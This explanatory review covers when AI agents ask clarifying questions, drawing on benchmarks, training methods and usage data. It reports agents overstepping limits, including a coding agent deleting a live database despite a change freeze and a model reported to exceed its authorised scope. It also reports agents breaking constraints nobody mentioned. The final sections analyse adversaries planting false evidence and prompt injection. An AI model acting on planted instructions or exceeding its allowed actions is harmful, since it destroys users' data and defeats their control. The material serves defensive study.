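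REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model by 13 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. However, the last REVOIR row shows that the stopping rule wasn't the main reason. That version also compared asking with acting, but it assigned probabilities to complete lists of preferences and did no better than ReAct. The stronger versions kept a separate probability for each preference. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test information gain or an entropy threshold in the kitchen task, so its results can't show how much the value of information contributed.

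### Acting first and accepting corrections

If a user can correct the assistant, acting is also a way to gather evidence. Suppose the file assistant believes there is a 70% chance that the user wants archiving, and that a correction takes 3 off the value of the outcome, as a question does. Asking first gives 10 − 3 = 7. Archiving first gives 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 9.1, because only the 30% of users who want deletion need to correct the assistant. Even if only a third of those users notice and correct the mistake, archiving first is worth 8.9. This doesn't apply to deleting first, because a correction would not bring the files back.

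REVOIR includes the possibility of a correction in the value of acting. It estimates the chance as 1 minus the probability of its leading hypothesis, which would be 30% here. In tests with the small Llama model, REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could correct it. Its total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, at the smallest word budget (the length of messages that users will read and write without penalty). The total fell at the six larger budgets, in one case from 5.6 to 3.9. The other methods' totals rose when users could correct them.

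These savings depend on users noticing mistakes, and the users were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues collected eight sets of volunteers' judgements on recorded conversations. Each volunteer read what the user had meant and decided whether the final answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user on 64 of the 71 answers it had accepted, but on only 8 of the 18 it had rejected. The researchers found that six of the answers people accepted looked satisfactory but conflicted with the intended meaning. Real users might therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated user did, in which case it would count some wrong answers as successes.

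Another kind of unhelpful simulated user brushed off 20% of questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR still scored highest with this user when the first answer was final. But these replies were easy to recognise as uninformative, so a user who confidently picks the wrong option would be a harder test.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, running under ReAct, asked for fewer clarifications as they raised its reasoning effort, and very few above the "low" setting. Its scores improved only slightly and inconsistently. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models use the extra reasoning mainly to compose a better answer and little of it to consider whether the user meant something else.

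With more than minimal reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered immediately and scored higher than all the methods that asked questions, including REVOIR, partly because it covered several meanings at once. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The judge didn't penalise length, and for a factual question a user may well prefer a list to being interrupted with a question, as the people who named all four drinks seem to have assumed. But an assistant asked to clear out a folder can't cover two readings of the request by both archiving and deleting the files.

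## Do today's AI agents ask when they should?

People often give an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, a loose request such as "clear out the old files". According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark of coding sessions, most real sessions with a coding agent open with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction, and the details come out later. Standard tests of coding agents give complete instructions, so they can't show whether an agent would notice missing details.

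To test whether agents ask when they should, researchers take a task with complete instructions, remove some of the information, and watch what the agent does. They usually add a simulated user that has the complete instructions and answers the agent's questions. An agent may fail to notice that information is missing, ask about the wrong thing, or get a useful answer and not use it.

Agents don't need to ask about every missing detail. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method that removes details from long tasks and then runs agents on the altered versions. A gap is "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail, "divergent" if their results vary, and "benign" if they work out the missing detail for themselves. This is a practical definition of when an agent should ask, but it depends on the agents tested, because a gap that is benign for a strong model may be outcome-critical for a weak one.

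### Noticing the gap

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real problem reports from software projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by removing code snippets and error messages. Agents received either the complete report or the shortened one, and were told either that they could ask questions or that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked.

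| Model | Mild prompt: shortened report | Mild prompt: complete report | Strong prompt: shortened report | Strong prompt: complete report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

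A stronger prompt made Llama ask about nearly every report, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the best models in the group at programming. Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the shortened reports and few of the complete ones, but it still missed 18% of the gaps with the strong prompt.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so they would have missed any from agents that explored the code for longer first. But the gaps in their reports, which GPT-4o wrote, were probably easier to notice than real ones. People who write incomplete reports tend to include more technical detail than GPT-4o did, which can make the reports look complete.

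These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two asked, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have done a lot of work based on a guess. Models also rarely asked questions in the puzzle task, where none asked on more than 17% of turns. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked less as its reasoning effort rose.

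### Limits that nobody mentioned

An agent that hasn't been told the goal tends to get stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that hasn't been told a constraint can finish the job without meeting an obstacle. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these cases on 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or compiling a report from sales data. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write versions of each task in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing, and the researchers reviewed them. They ran five models in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model context and runs its tools, for 20,160 runs in total.

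Nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of every run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the complete task. The table shows the versions with missing information.

| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if questions were answered |
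|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as many tasks as agents with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every task they finished. Users who forget to mention a limit can therefore expect agents to break it. It seems harsh to count this as failure, since a person given the same instructions might have broken the rule too.

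The last column also gives a rough idea of how often agents asked. They succeeded on about three-quarters of complete tasks, so the 3.2-point gain on tasks with missing constraints implies that they asked in only about 4% of those runs. The same calculation gives about a third for runs with missing goals. Agents apparently ask when they don't know how to continue, and much less often when they could continue but perhaps shouldn't. The file assistant, for example, would be more likely to ask which folder the user means than whether anyone else is still using the drafts.

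How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Across all the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. A measured rate of asking therefore applies to the model and harness together, and may change if a developer puts the same model into a different harness.

### Asking about the wrong thing

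A question is useful only if its answer could change what the agent does. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, based a test on this idea, using 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. They left out some facts that would change the best plan and some similarly worded facts that would not.

Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that didn't. Asking questions at random would have uncovered about the same share of each, so the models did only slightly better than chance. Their initial plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks when information was missing, compared with 5–28% when they had all the facts from the start. This suggests the models could use the information once they had it but were bad at working out which facts they needed.

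Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that some models asked unhelpful questions. Llama asked general ones, such as whether there were any existing workarounds. Deepseek asked about implementation details that the person reporting a problem often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked what behaviour the person wanted, which they couldn't learn from the code. They learned roughly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

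### Using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also measured how much asking helps by running a version of their test in which the agent had to ask the user questions. GPT-4o played the user. It was given the complete report and the files that needed changing, and if the agent asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have that information. All six models solved significantly more problems than when they worked from the shortened report without asking, with a largest gain of 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete reports, while Llama reached 54%.

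Part of the shortfall came from answers that made no difference. After the user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it searched the code for them anyway. Its success rate was no higher on problems where it had this information than on those where it didn't. It may have been more likely to ask when problems were harder, but the records of its work suggest that it was following a fixed routine.

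In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on tasks where an answer could help or get in the way. They started with tasks that at least two of three models could solve from complete instructions, then used language models to introduce one of four faults. The next table covers the tasks that involved an operating system or a database.

| Fault in the request | Relative fall in success without questions | Average gain from asking |
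|---|---|---|
| The user's goal is unclear or misstated | 44% | 8.9 points |
| The request assumes something false | 41% | 8.4 points |
| A necessary value is missing or wrong | 50% | 19.8 points |
| The wording is ambiguous | 46% | 14.8 points |

Asking helped most when the agent needed a specific value, such as a date. It helped much less when the problem was the goal itself. Llama 4 gained 27 points in those cases, nearly half of the seven models' combined gain, and the other six gained 5.9 points on average. An agent can easily notice that a date is missing, but if it has the wrong goal in mind, it may have no reason to think anything is missing.

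Letting agents ask questions made them less successful on tasks that used online services. When the wording was ambiguous, success fell by 25 points on average. Bao and colleagues found that after switching to conversation, some agents no longer formatted their requests to the services correctly. Others mistook a technical error for an ambiguity and gave up. Designers who let agents ask questions therefore have to check that this doesn't disrupt the rest of the agents' work.

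They also looked at tasks involving high-risk tools, and counted an agent as safe if it asked an effective question before using one or never used one. Agents were safe in only about 29% of these tasks when the request contained a false assumption or lacked a value, and in nearly 60% when the goal was unclear.

### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Language models learn mainly from answering questions, so ordinary training gives them little practice in asking. One alternative is to reward a question for how much its answer helps the model identify the user's goal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, did this with a small model that watches an agent at work and can interrupt with a question. It learned from simulated customer service for a shop, in which the researchers knew each customer's goal:

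1. The small model reads the conversation so far and writes several possible questions. It can also decide that no question is necessary.
2. A simulated customer answers each question, but reveals information only if the question is specific and relevant.
3. The same model calculates how probable it finds a written statement of the true goal, both before and after seeing the question and answer.
4. The increase is the reward. Not asking earns zero.
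5. Training makes questions with above-average rewards more likely.

If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G^*$ the true goal, written in $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Bigl[\ln P(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \ln P(G^* \mid x)\Bigr].$$

For example, a reward of 0.15, about the average after 200 rounds of training, means each token of the true goal became 1.16 times as probable on average. A whole goal of 20 tokens would then be about 20 times as probable as before.

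This reward differs from the information gain that an assistant can calculate while it works. An assistant that becomes confident in the wrong goal has reduced its entropy, so it would calculate a positive information gain. Its reward would be negative, because it now assigns the true goal a lower probability. Only a training environment can provide this correction, since it requires knowing what the user wants.

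The table shows results with Qwen3-8B as the agent, averaged over the shop and an airline absent from the small model's training.

| How the model that asks questions was trained | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a language model that judged the quality of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for the probability of the true goal after the answer | 12.8% | 2.4 |
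| Rewarded for the increase in that probability | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| No questions, but the agent knew the full goal | 18.0% | 0 |

Rewarding questions that looked good made the agent succeed less often than asking nothing did. With the trained model, the agent succeeded almost as often as one that knew the full goal, but even the agent that knew the goal failed 82% of the time. So most of the failures had causes other than not knowing what the customer wanted.

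The fourth row is puzzling because subtracting the earlier log probability should not change which questions earn above-average rewards. All the questions in a comparison follow the same conversation, so the subtraction shifts their rewards equally. The difference may come from how each version rewarded staying silent, or partly from chance, because the tests had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

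The trained model raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. All five agents improved, so the overall gain is less likely to be due to chance, although they all faced the same 165 tasks.

### Learning what to ask when questions are limited

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, rewarded a model for the final result of a conversation instead of for each question. Their assistant, Qwen3-8B, writes descriptions for an image generator. They trained it as follows:

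1. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into separate details, each with a yes-or-no test such as "Is the car red?"
2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 of the details, and a language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user who knows the full description answers only what it asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and another model checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share it recovered.
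5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training favours what it did in the attempts that scored above average.

When the user answered every question, training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without asking questions, the trained assistant recovered about 14% and the untrained one about 15%. Training therefore improved how the assistant asked questions and used the answers, but did not make it better at guessing.

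The training was less successful at teaching the assistants when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, they stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less, probably because they had practised with a fixed number of questions, so training never rewarded a good decision about stopping. Another version, trained with users who might lose patience at any point, was expected to learn to ask the most important questions first. It did no better with impatient users than the version trained on patient ones (65.9% compared with 69.1%).

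They then tested the patient-trained assistant on 76 people in 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, asked for an image that matched it, and answered as many questions as they liked.

| | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per round | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time per round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the target | 0.018 | 0.035 |
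| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant got better results from fewer but longer exchanges. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn how to question real people by training with simulated users. But the participants could see the target throughout, so they never had to decide what they wanted. The similarity scores also don't show whether people liked the images more.

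Neither training method directly penalizes interrupting someone. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for household robots that does. It divides the robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. A robot that asks a question on half of its steps has to be right 90% of the time to match that. The score treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a robot that never asked could score well even if its few mistakes were disastrous.

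### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user lets researchers score an agent's questions exactly, but that user always has a complete, settled goal. An agent trained or tested this way never encounters someone who hasn't decided what they want, makes up an answer, or changes their mind after seeing a draft.

Simulated users are also unusually cooperative. Deng and colleagues had to make their simulated user stricter, because a helpful user would reveal the goal even in reply to a vague question, so the model could earn rewards without learning to ask well. Bao and colleagues varied the user's personality and found that agents succeeded on 70% of tasks with a hurried, impulsive user, but on only 57% with one who avoided giving details. A benchmark with only cooperative users will overstate how much asking questions helps.

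In the simulations, users lost patience at random, no matter how good the questions were, but participants in the study with real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that these participants stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. Simulations also can't show whether being asked questions makes people check the result less carefully, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

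### Asking in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of real-world interactions with the company's models, including those in Claude Code, its coding agent. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. This comparison used a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, according to a caption reproduced by MarketNews.

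Few of these stops seem to have been about unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the most common reasons for stopping as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). If these shares also held for the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns on those goals. That figure leaves out offers of a choice between approaches, which may also reveal what someone wants.

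As people gain experience with the agent, the share of sessions in which they let it run without approving each action rises from about 20% to over 40%, according to CFA UK. The share of turns they interrupt also rises, from 5% to around 9%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have less need to interrupt.

Claude's own stops can clearly be a form of oversight, as Anthropic presents them, but the logs don't show whether it asked at the right times. Judging that would require knowing how many requests were unclear, including those where Claude guessed without asking. An interruption by the user doesn't necessarily mean that Claude misread them. Darwin AI attributes 32% of interruptions to missing technical context, and 7% came from people who had enough help to continue alone. Users also often keep results they didn't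 intend, so a session without interruptions may still contain a misreading.

Other possible reasons people interrupt less often than Claude asks are that its questions prevent some interruptions, or that people aren't watching closely enough to interrupt. The figures come from users of a single coding tool, many of whom can read the code and spot a mistake. People who use agents for other work may notice fewer mistakes and so interrupt less.

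### What developers tell their models to do

Developers publish rules for how their models should handle unclear requests. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". According to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version lists stating assumptions and asking questions as a guideline, its lowest level of authority.

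OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. This resembles a rule based on the value of information, because it lets an agent guess when a mistake would do little harm. But the rules leave the model to judge what is "appropriate", and an agent can only control the side effects it recognises as unwanted. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested without constraints could have followed this rule and still broken every limit the user forgot to mention.

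Asking questions also doesn't help if an agent already knows what the user wants and does something else. In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent deleted his live database anyway. No reasonable reading of a freeze permits deleting a database, so the agent disregarded his intention, and his answer to a clarifying question would only have repeated the order. A system that denied the agent permission to delete the data would have prevented the loss.

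The other case is less clear. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The model disregarded that scope if the testers had stated it, but if it had to infer the scope, it may have misread what they wanted, like an agent whose user forgot to mention a limit. Testers can tell these explanations apart by having a model describe its limits before it starts work, because a model that describes them correctly and then exceeds them has not misunderstood them.

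## What happens to a stopping rule when the evidence is manipulated?

A stopping rule treats every clue as evidence of what the user wants. But someone else who wants the file assistant to delete a folder may be able to plant or alter those clues, for example by editing an activity log.

In the earlier example, the assistant acts when one reading leads by four clues, and each clue is 70% reliable. Suppose someone replaces a random share ε of the clues with ones that point to the wrong reading. A clue then points the right way with probability $q = 0.7(1-\varepsilon)$, and the probability that the assistant is right when it stops is

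$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{q^4}{q^4 + (1-q)^4}.$$

The assistant knows nothing about the replacements, so it reports 96.7% confidence in every row of this table.

| Share of clues replaced | Clues that point the right way | How often the assistant is right | Average number of clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 96.7% | 9.3 |
| 10% | 63% | 89% | 12.1 |
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 14.9 |
| 2/7 (about 29%) | 50% | 50% | 16.0 |
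| 40% | 42% | 22% | 14.2 |

If the share is more than two sevenths, the assistant is wrong more often than right. The number of clues it needs is some sign of a problem, but doesn't show how bad the problem is. An average of about 14 or 15 clues could mean that the assistant is right 72% of the time or only 22%.

### Why more evidence stops helping

A cautious designer might make the assistant wait until the evidence favors one answer by a wider margin. This works well if the share of false clues is small, but it backfires if the share is large.

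| Lead required | Stated confidence | Right with 10% replaced | Right with 20% replaced | Right with 30% replaced | Right with 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.7% | 89% | 72% | 46% | 22% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 87% | 42% | 7% |
| 16 | 99.9999% | 99.98% | 98% | 35% | 0.6% |

More clues give the assistant a better estimate of the share that favours each option, but whoever altered the clues now partly determines that share. The assistant's user model predicts that 70% of clues will favour archiving if the user wants archiving, and 30% if the user wants deletion. If the user wants archiving but someone replaces 40% of the clues with ones that favour deletion, only 42% favour archiving. That is closer to 30% than to 70%, so additional clues tend to make the assistant more certain that the user wants deletion.

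As with the person walking to the unlisted destination C, the average change in the log odds per clue is the difference between two divergences. For the right reading, it is 0.34 with no tampering, 0.10 with 20% of the clues replaced, and −0.14 with 40% replaced. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) proves that if the average is negative, the error rate approaches 100% as the system demands more evidence. This holds whether someone altered the clues or the designer made an honest mistake in the user model.

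If the average is still positive, the designer can compensate by raising the threshold. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas show that, as error rates approach zero, the adjusted test does as well as one built for the altered clues. But the designer has to know what the altered clues look like to choose the right threshold.

Small changes also matter more than one might expect. In a test with a fixed number of clues $n$, the error rate shrinks roughly as $e^{-nE}$, where a larger $E$ means faster progress. If the real probabilities can differ from the assumed ones by a small amount $r$ (measured by a divergence), then in the worst case

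$$E_{\text{worst}} \approx E - \sqrt{\theta r},$$

where θ depends on the test. Because of the square root, a mismatch one hundredth as large still does a tenth of the damage.

The same formula, with a smaller θ, applies to an adversary who tampers with the record after the clues arrive. In the paper's numerical example, θ is 1.136 for a mismatch and 0.854 for tampering, so an adversary who tampers needs a budget about a third larger to do as much harm. This compares the worst possible mismatch with the worst possible tampering, so it doesn't mean that tampering is less harmful than ordinary noise. For sequential tests, the paper gives only a bound on the damage from tampering, which is too imprecise for the same comparison.

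### Why a reacting adversary is worse than noise

Random noise points both ways, so much of it cancels out. If someone replaces a fifth of the clues with coin flips, 66% of all clues still point the right way. Even if they replaced 90%, the right reading would keep a slight advantage, and a stopping rule that required a large enough lead would select it.

An adversary who always plants wrong clues does more damage, but if they choose which clues to replace at random, some replacements change nothing, because 30% of the clues were already wrong. An adversary who sees each clue first can alter only the correct ones. The table shows how often the assistant is right under each kind of interference, again with a lead of four and a stated confidence of 96.7%.

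| Share of clues altered | Replaced with coin flips | Random clues replaced with wrong ones | Only right clues turned into wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 89% | 84% |
| 20% | 93% | 72% | 50% |
| 30% | 91% | 46% | 16% |
| 40% | 88% | 22% | 3% |

An adversary who sees the clues therefore needs to alter only 20% of them, instead of 29%, to make the assistant no better than a coin flip.

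In these figures, the adversary still spreads its changes evenly over all decisions, but it could do more damage by concentrating them. To force a wrong decision, it only has to make the first four clues wrong, which takes an average of 2.8 changes. By altering a tenth of all clues, it could dictate 28% of the assistant's decisions and leave the rest alone. The assistant would be right about 70% of the time overall, but wrong in every case the adversary chose, presumably the ones that mattered most. The average rate of tampering is therefore a poor measure of the risk to any one decision.

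### Tests designed for an adversary

The statistician Peter Huber published a robust version of Wald's test in 1965. His model assumes that each observation comes from the expected distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some arbitrary distribution with probability ε. Huber caps the likelihood ratio of each observation so that no single one can move the result very far. The caps depend on ε, which the designer has to choose in advance, and they limit the error rate for every kind of contamination that the model allows.

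Huber's adversary doesn't react to anything. Modak, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, allow one that sees all the past observations and then chooses the probabilities for the next. For the file assistant, with up to a fifth of the clues replaced at random, their test works roughly as follows:

1. The designer works out which probabilities the adversary could produce under each reading. If the user wants archiving, between 56% and 76% of clues can favour archiving. If the user wants deletion, between 24% and 44% can.
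2. The designer finds the two closest possibilities, which are 56% and 44%.
3. The assistant updates as if those were the true probabilities. Each clue now multiplies the odds by 56/44, or 1.27, instead of 2.33.
4. It acts when the evidence ratio for one reading reaches $1/\beta$, where β is the error rate that the designer will accept.

In general, the closest pair can depend on the direction in which the designer measures the divergence, so the full test keeps two running totals. In this example both directions give the same pair, and Huber's caps would give the same test.

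Whatever the adversary does within its limits, the error rate is at most β. The average number of clues is at most about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{D(p^* \,\|\, q^*)},$$

where $p^*$ and $q^*$ are the closest pair. The denominator is what makes the protection expensive. To be right 96.7% of the time with a fifth of the clues replaced, the assistant needs a lead of 14 instead of 4. That takes about 109 clues on average under attack. Even if nobody is tampering it takes 35, compared with 9.3 for the ordinary test.

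The guarantee requires that the two sets of possibilities don't overlap. If the adversary can replace two sevenths of the clues, it can make exactly half of them favour archiving, regardless of what the user wants. The two readings then produce identical evidence, so no test could tell them apart. A better stopping rule therefore wouldn't remove the limit in the four-clue example, which comes from the clues themselves.

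Modak and colleagues also assume that every observation is possible under both hypotheses, so no observation can conclusively prove either one. They find that, in the limit of very low error rates, an adversary that studies the past does no more damage than one that ignores it and uses the closest pair every time. This is consistent with the examples above, because the adversary in their model faces the same limit on every observation, so it can't save up its changes for an important decision or pick out the clues most worth altering.

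### Allowing the system to abstain

A system can also refuse to decide if the evidence looks wrong. With 40% of the clues replaced, about 58% favour deletion and 42% favour archiving, a split that neither reading predicts. A test that only compares how well the two readings fit ignores that information.

Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, study a test that can abstain. Their system collects a fixed number of observations and measures how often each value appears. If those proportions are close to what one hypothesis predicts, it chooses that hypothesis, and otherwise it abstains. Abstaining counts as an error only if nobody has tampered with the observations.

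Suppose the file assistant collects 100 clues. It archives if between 60 and 80 favour archiving, deletes if between 20 and 40 do, and abstains otherwise. If the user wants archiving, about 70 clues will favour it. An adversary would have to change about 30 of them to cause a deletion, compared with just over 20 if the assistant followed the majority. Without tampering, the assistant would abstain about 2% of the time.

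Managoli and colleagues consider three adversaries, all of which see every original observation before they change anything:

- Chance gives the adversary access to each observation independently, with probability ε.
- Chance gives it access to a fixed share ε of the observations.
- The adversary chooses which observations to alter, up to a share ε.

The same test works against all three, and the designer can run it without knowing ε. If ε is small enough, every kind of error becomes exponentially rarer as the number of observations grows, and the paper gives the best possible rates. An adversary does better with independent access than with a fixed share, because it will occasionally get many more observations than usual. Seeing the original observations improves an adversary's rate only if it can choose which ones to alter.

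An adversary can easily make the assistant abstain. In the example with 100 clues, changing 11 is enough to stop it from deciding. If the assistant abstains by asking the user, this takes some of the user's time. If it has nobody to ask, the adversary can block it at any time. An assistant also usually has far fewer than 100 clues. With 19 clues, the ranges would overlap if they were wide enough to keep false abstentions equally rare.

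### Probing someone who may be deceptive

A system that chooses its own questions or observations can sometimes get around planted evidence, but the other party may adapt to its choices. Ghose and colleagues' hide-and-seek robot, for example, assumed the hider would follow one of the routes on the robot's list.

In *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shen and How (2019) simulated an observer that had ten rounds to find out whether another party was neutral or hostile. In each round, the observer chose one of three probes and watched the reaction. A hostile party could hide its intentions by behaving like a neutral one.

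Shen and How compared two observers. The first used a planning method that allows for some error in its model of the other party, and it always chose the same probe for a given belief. The second chose its probes partly at random. They trained the second observer on hostile parties that varied in how rational and how deceptive they were, and rewarded it both for becoming certain and for staying unpredictable.

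Both observers then faced two hostile parties unlike the ones they were designed for. The first followed a deceptive strategy the researchers wrote by hand. It could steer the predictable observer's belief, and that observer ended up giving the truth a much lower probability than the randomised observer did. The second learned its own strategy and could see the observer's belief. The randomised observer did better against this one too, but only slightly.

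The result suggests that gathering evidence in a predictable way is a weakness. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from randomness, because the better observer had also trained on a wider range of opponents. The comparison with the hand-written strategy measured only how well each observer recognised hostile parties. An observer that suspected everyone would do well on that measure, so it also matters how often each one suspected neutral parties. Shen and How acknowledge that their method still needs a model of how the other party behaves, which may be hard to build outside a simple simulation.

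Randomness also makes an observer less efficient with people who have nothing to hide. In the earlier folder example, one question was worth 1 bit and the other 0.81 bits, so an assistant that chose between them at random would learn 0.91 bits on average from its first question. The loss is small if the alternatives are nearly as good as the best question, but large if only one question is useful.

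### What the other defences cost

Capping the weight of each clue is the simplest protection against a single very persuasive piece of false evidence. Suppose the assistant starts at 50% confidence that the user wants some files deleted and deletes them at 95%, which requires log odds of ln 19, or 2.94. It finds a note that, under its user model, is 100 times as likely if the user wants the files deleted than if the user doesn't. The note adds 4.6 to the log odds, so the assistant deletes the files on that evidence alone. If each clue's log-likelihood ratio is capped at 1, the note raises the assistant's confidence to only 73%, and it needs at least three clues to pass the threshold.

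The cap applies to honest evidence too. If the user says "delete the whole folder", the assistant would have to hear the equivalent three times. A designer could exempt what the user says directly, but the exemption is only as safe as the assistant's ability to tell who said it. The cap also doesn't stop many small lies from adding up. An ordinary clue in the four-clue test adds 0.85, which is below the cap, so the cap wouldn't change any of that test's accuracy figures.

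Requiring clues from independent sources makes it harder for an adversary to plant many small lies. Suppose an adversary has a 10% chance of controlling any one source. If four clues come from the same log, the adversary has a 10% chance of controlling them all. If they come from four separate sources, and control of one doesn't make control of another more likely, the chance is 1 in 10,000. But an assistant may have only two or three sources of evidence about a user. Sources that look separate may also copy from each other, so that the assistant counts the same evidence twice.

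A designer can also put a ceiling on the confidence that the assistant reports. Suppose there is a probability $c$ that someone controls the whole log and makes it favour deletion whatever the user wants. Starting from 50/50, even an unlimited number of clues for deletion can raise the assistant's confidence in deletion only to

$$\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If $c$ is 5%, the ceiling is 95.2%, which leaves at least a 4.8% chance that the user wants archiving. With the values used earlier for the folder request, deleting is better than archiving only if that chance is below about 3.5%, so no amount of evidence from the log could justify deleting the folder without asking. The assistant would need confirmation from a source the adversary doesn't control.

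The drawback is that honest users have to answer a question even when the log was right. Nobody can calculate $c$ from the clues, because a carefully altered log looks just like an unaltered one.

For the same reason, the assistant can't report a single number that is calibrated both with and without tampering. If a tenth of the clues might be false, it could report 89% instead of 96.7%, but it would then be underconfident whenever nobody had altered the clues. The past frequency of attacks doesn't reliably show which figure is better, because anyone who learns that the assistant relies on its log has a new reason to alter the log.

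## How are deployed assistants misled about what their users want?

AI assistants read emails, web pages and files while they work, and people other than the user wrote much of that text. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* defines a *prompt injection* as a harmful instruction, often placed inside ordinary content, that tricks an AI into doing something the user didn't intend. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that attackers only need to put text where the assistant will read it, so they don't need access to the user's conversation.

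### Who wrote the instruction?

Suppose the file assistant is 30% confident that the user wants the old files deleted. It then opens a document in the folder and finds a line saying that the owner wants them deleted. If the user wrote the line, it is strong evidence. For example, if a user who wants the files deleted is 20 times as likely to write it as one who wants them archived, the odds on deletion rise from 3:7 to 60:7, and the assistant's confidence rises to about 90%.

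If an outsider wrote the line, and would have written it whatever the user wanted, the assistant was equally likely to find it in either case. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the belief should stay at 30%. The wording is the same whoever wrote it, so the assistant can't tell from the line which calculation applies.

Often the assistant doesn't know whether the user or an outsider wrote a document, so it has to allow for both. Suppose 2% of users who want deletion would leave such a line in a file, compared with 0.1% of users who want archiving, and outsiders plant one in 1% of all files. The assistant would then find the line about 3% of the time if the user wants deletion and 1.1% of the time if they want archiving. The ratio between these rates falls from 20 to 2.7, and the assistant's belief that the user wants deletion rises only to 54%. Even rare planted lines can make the evidence weak,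 because users rarely write such lines themselves.

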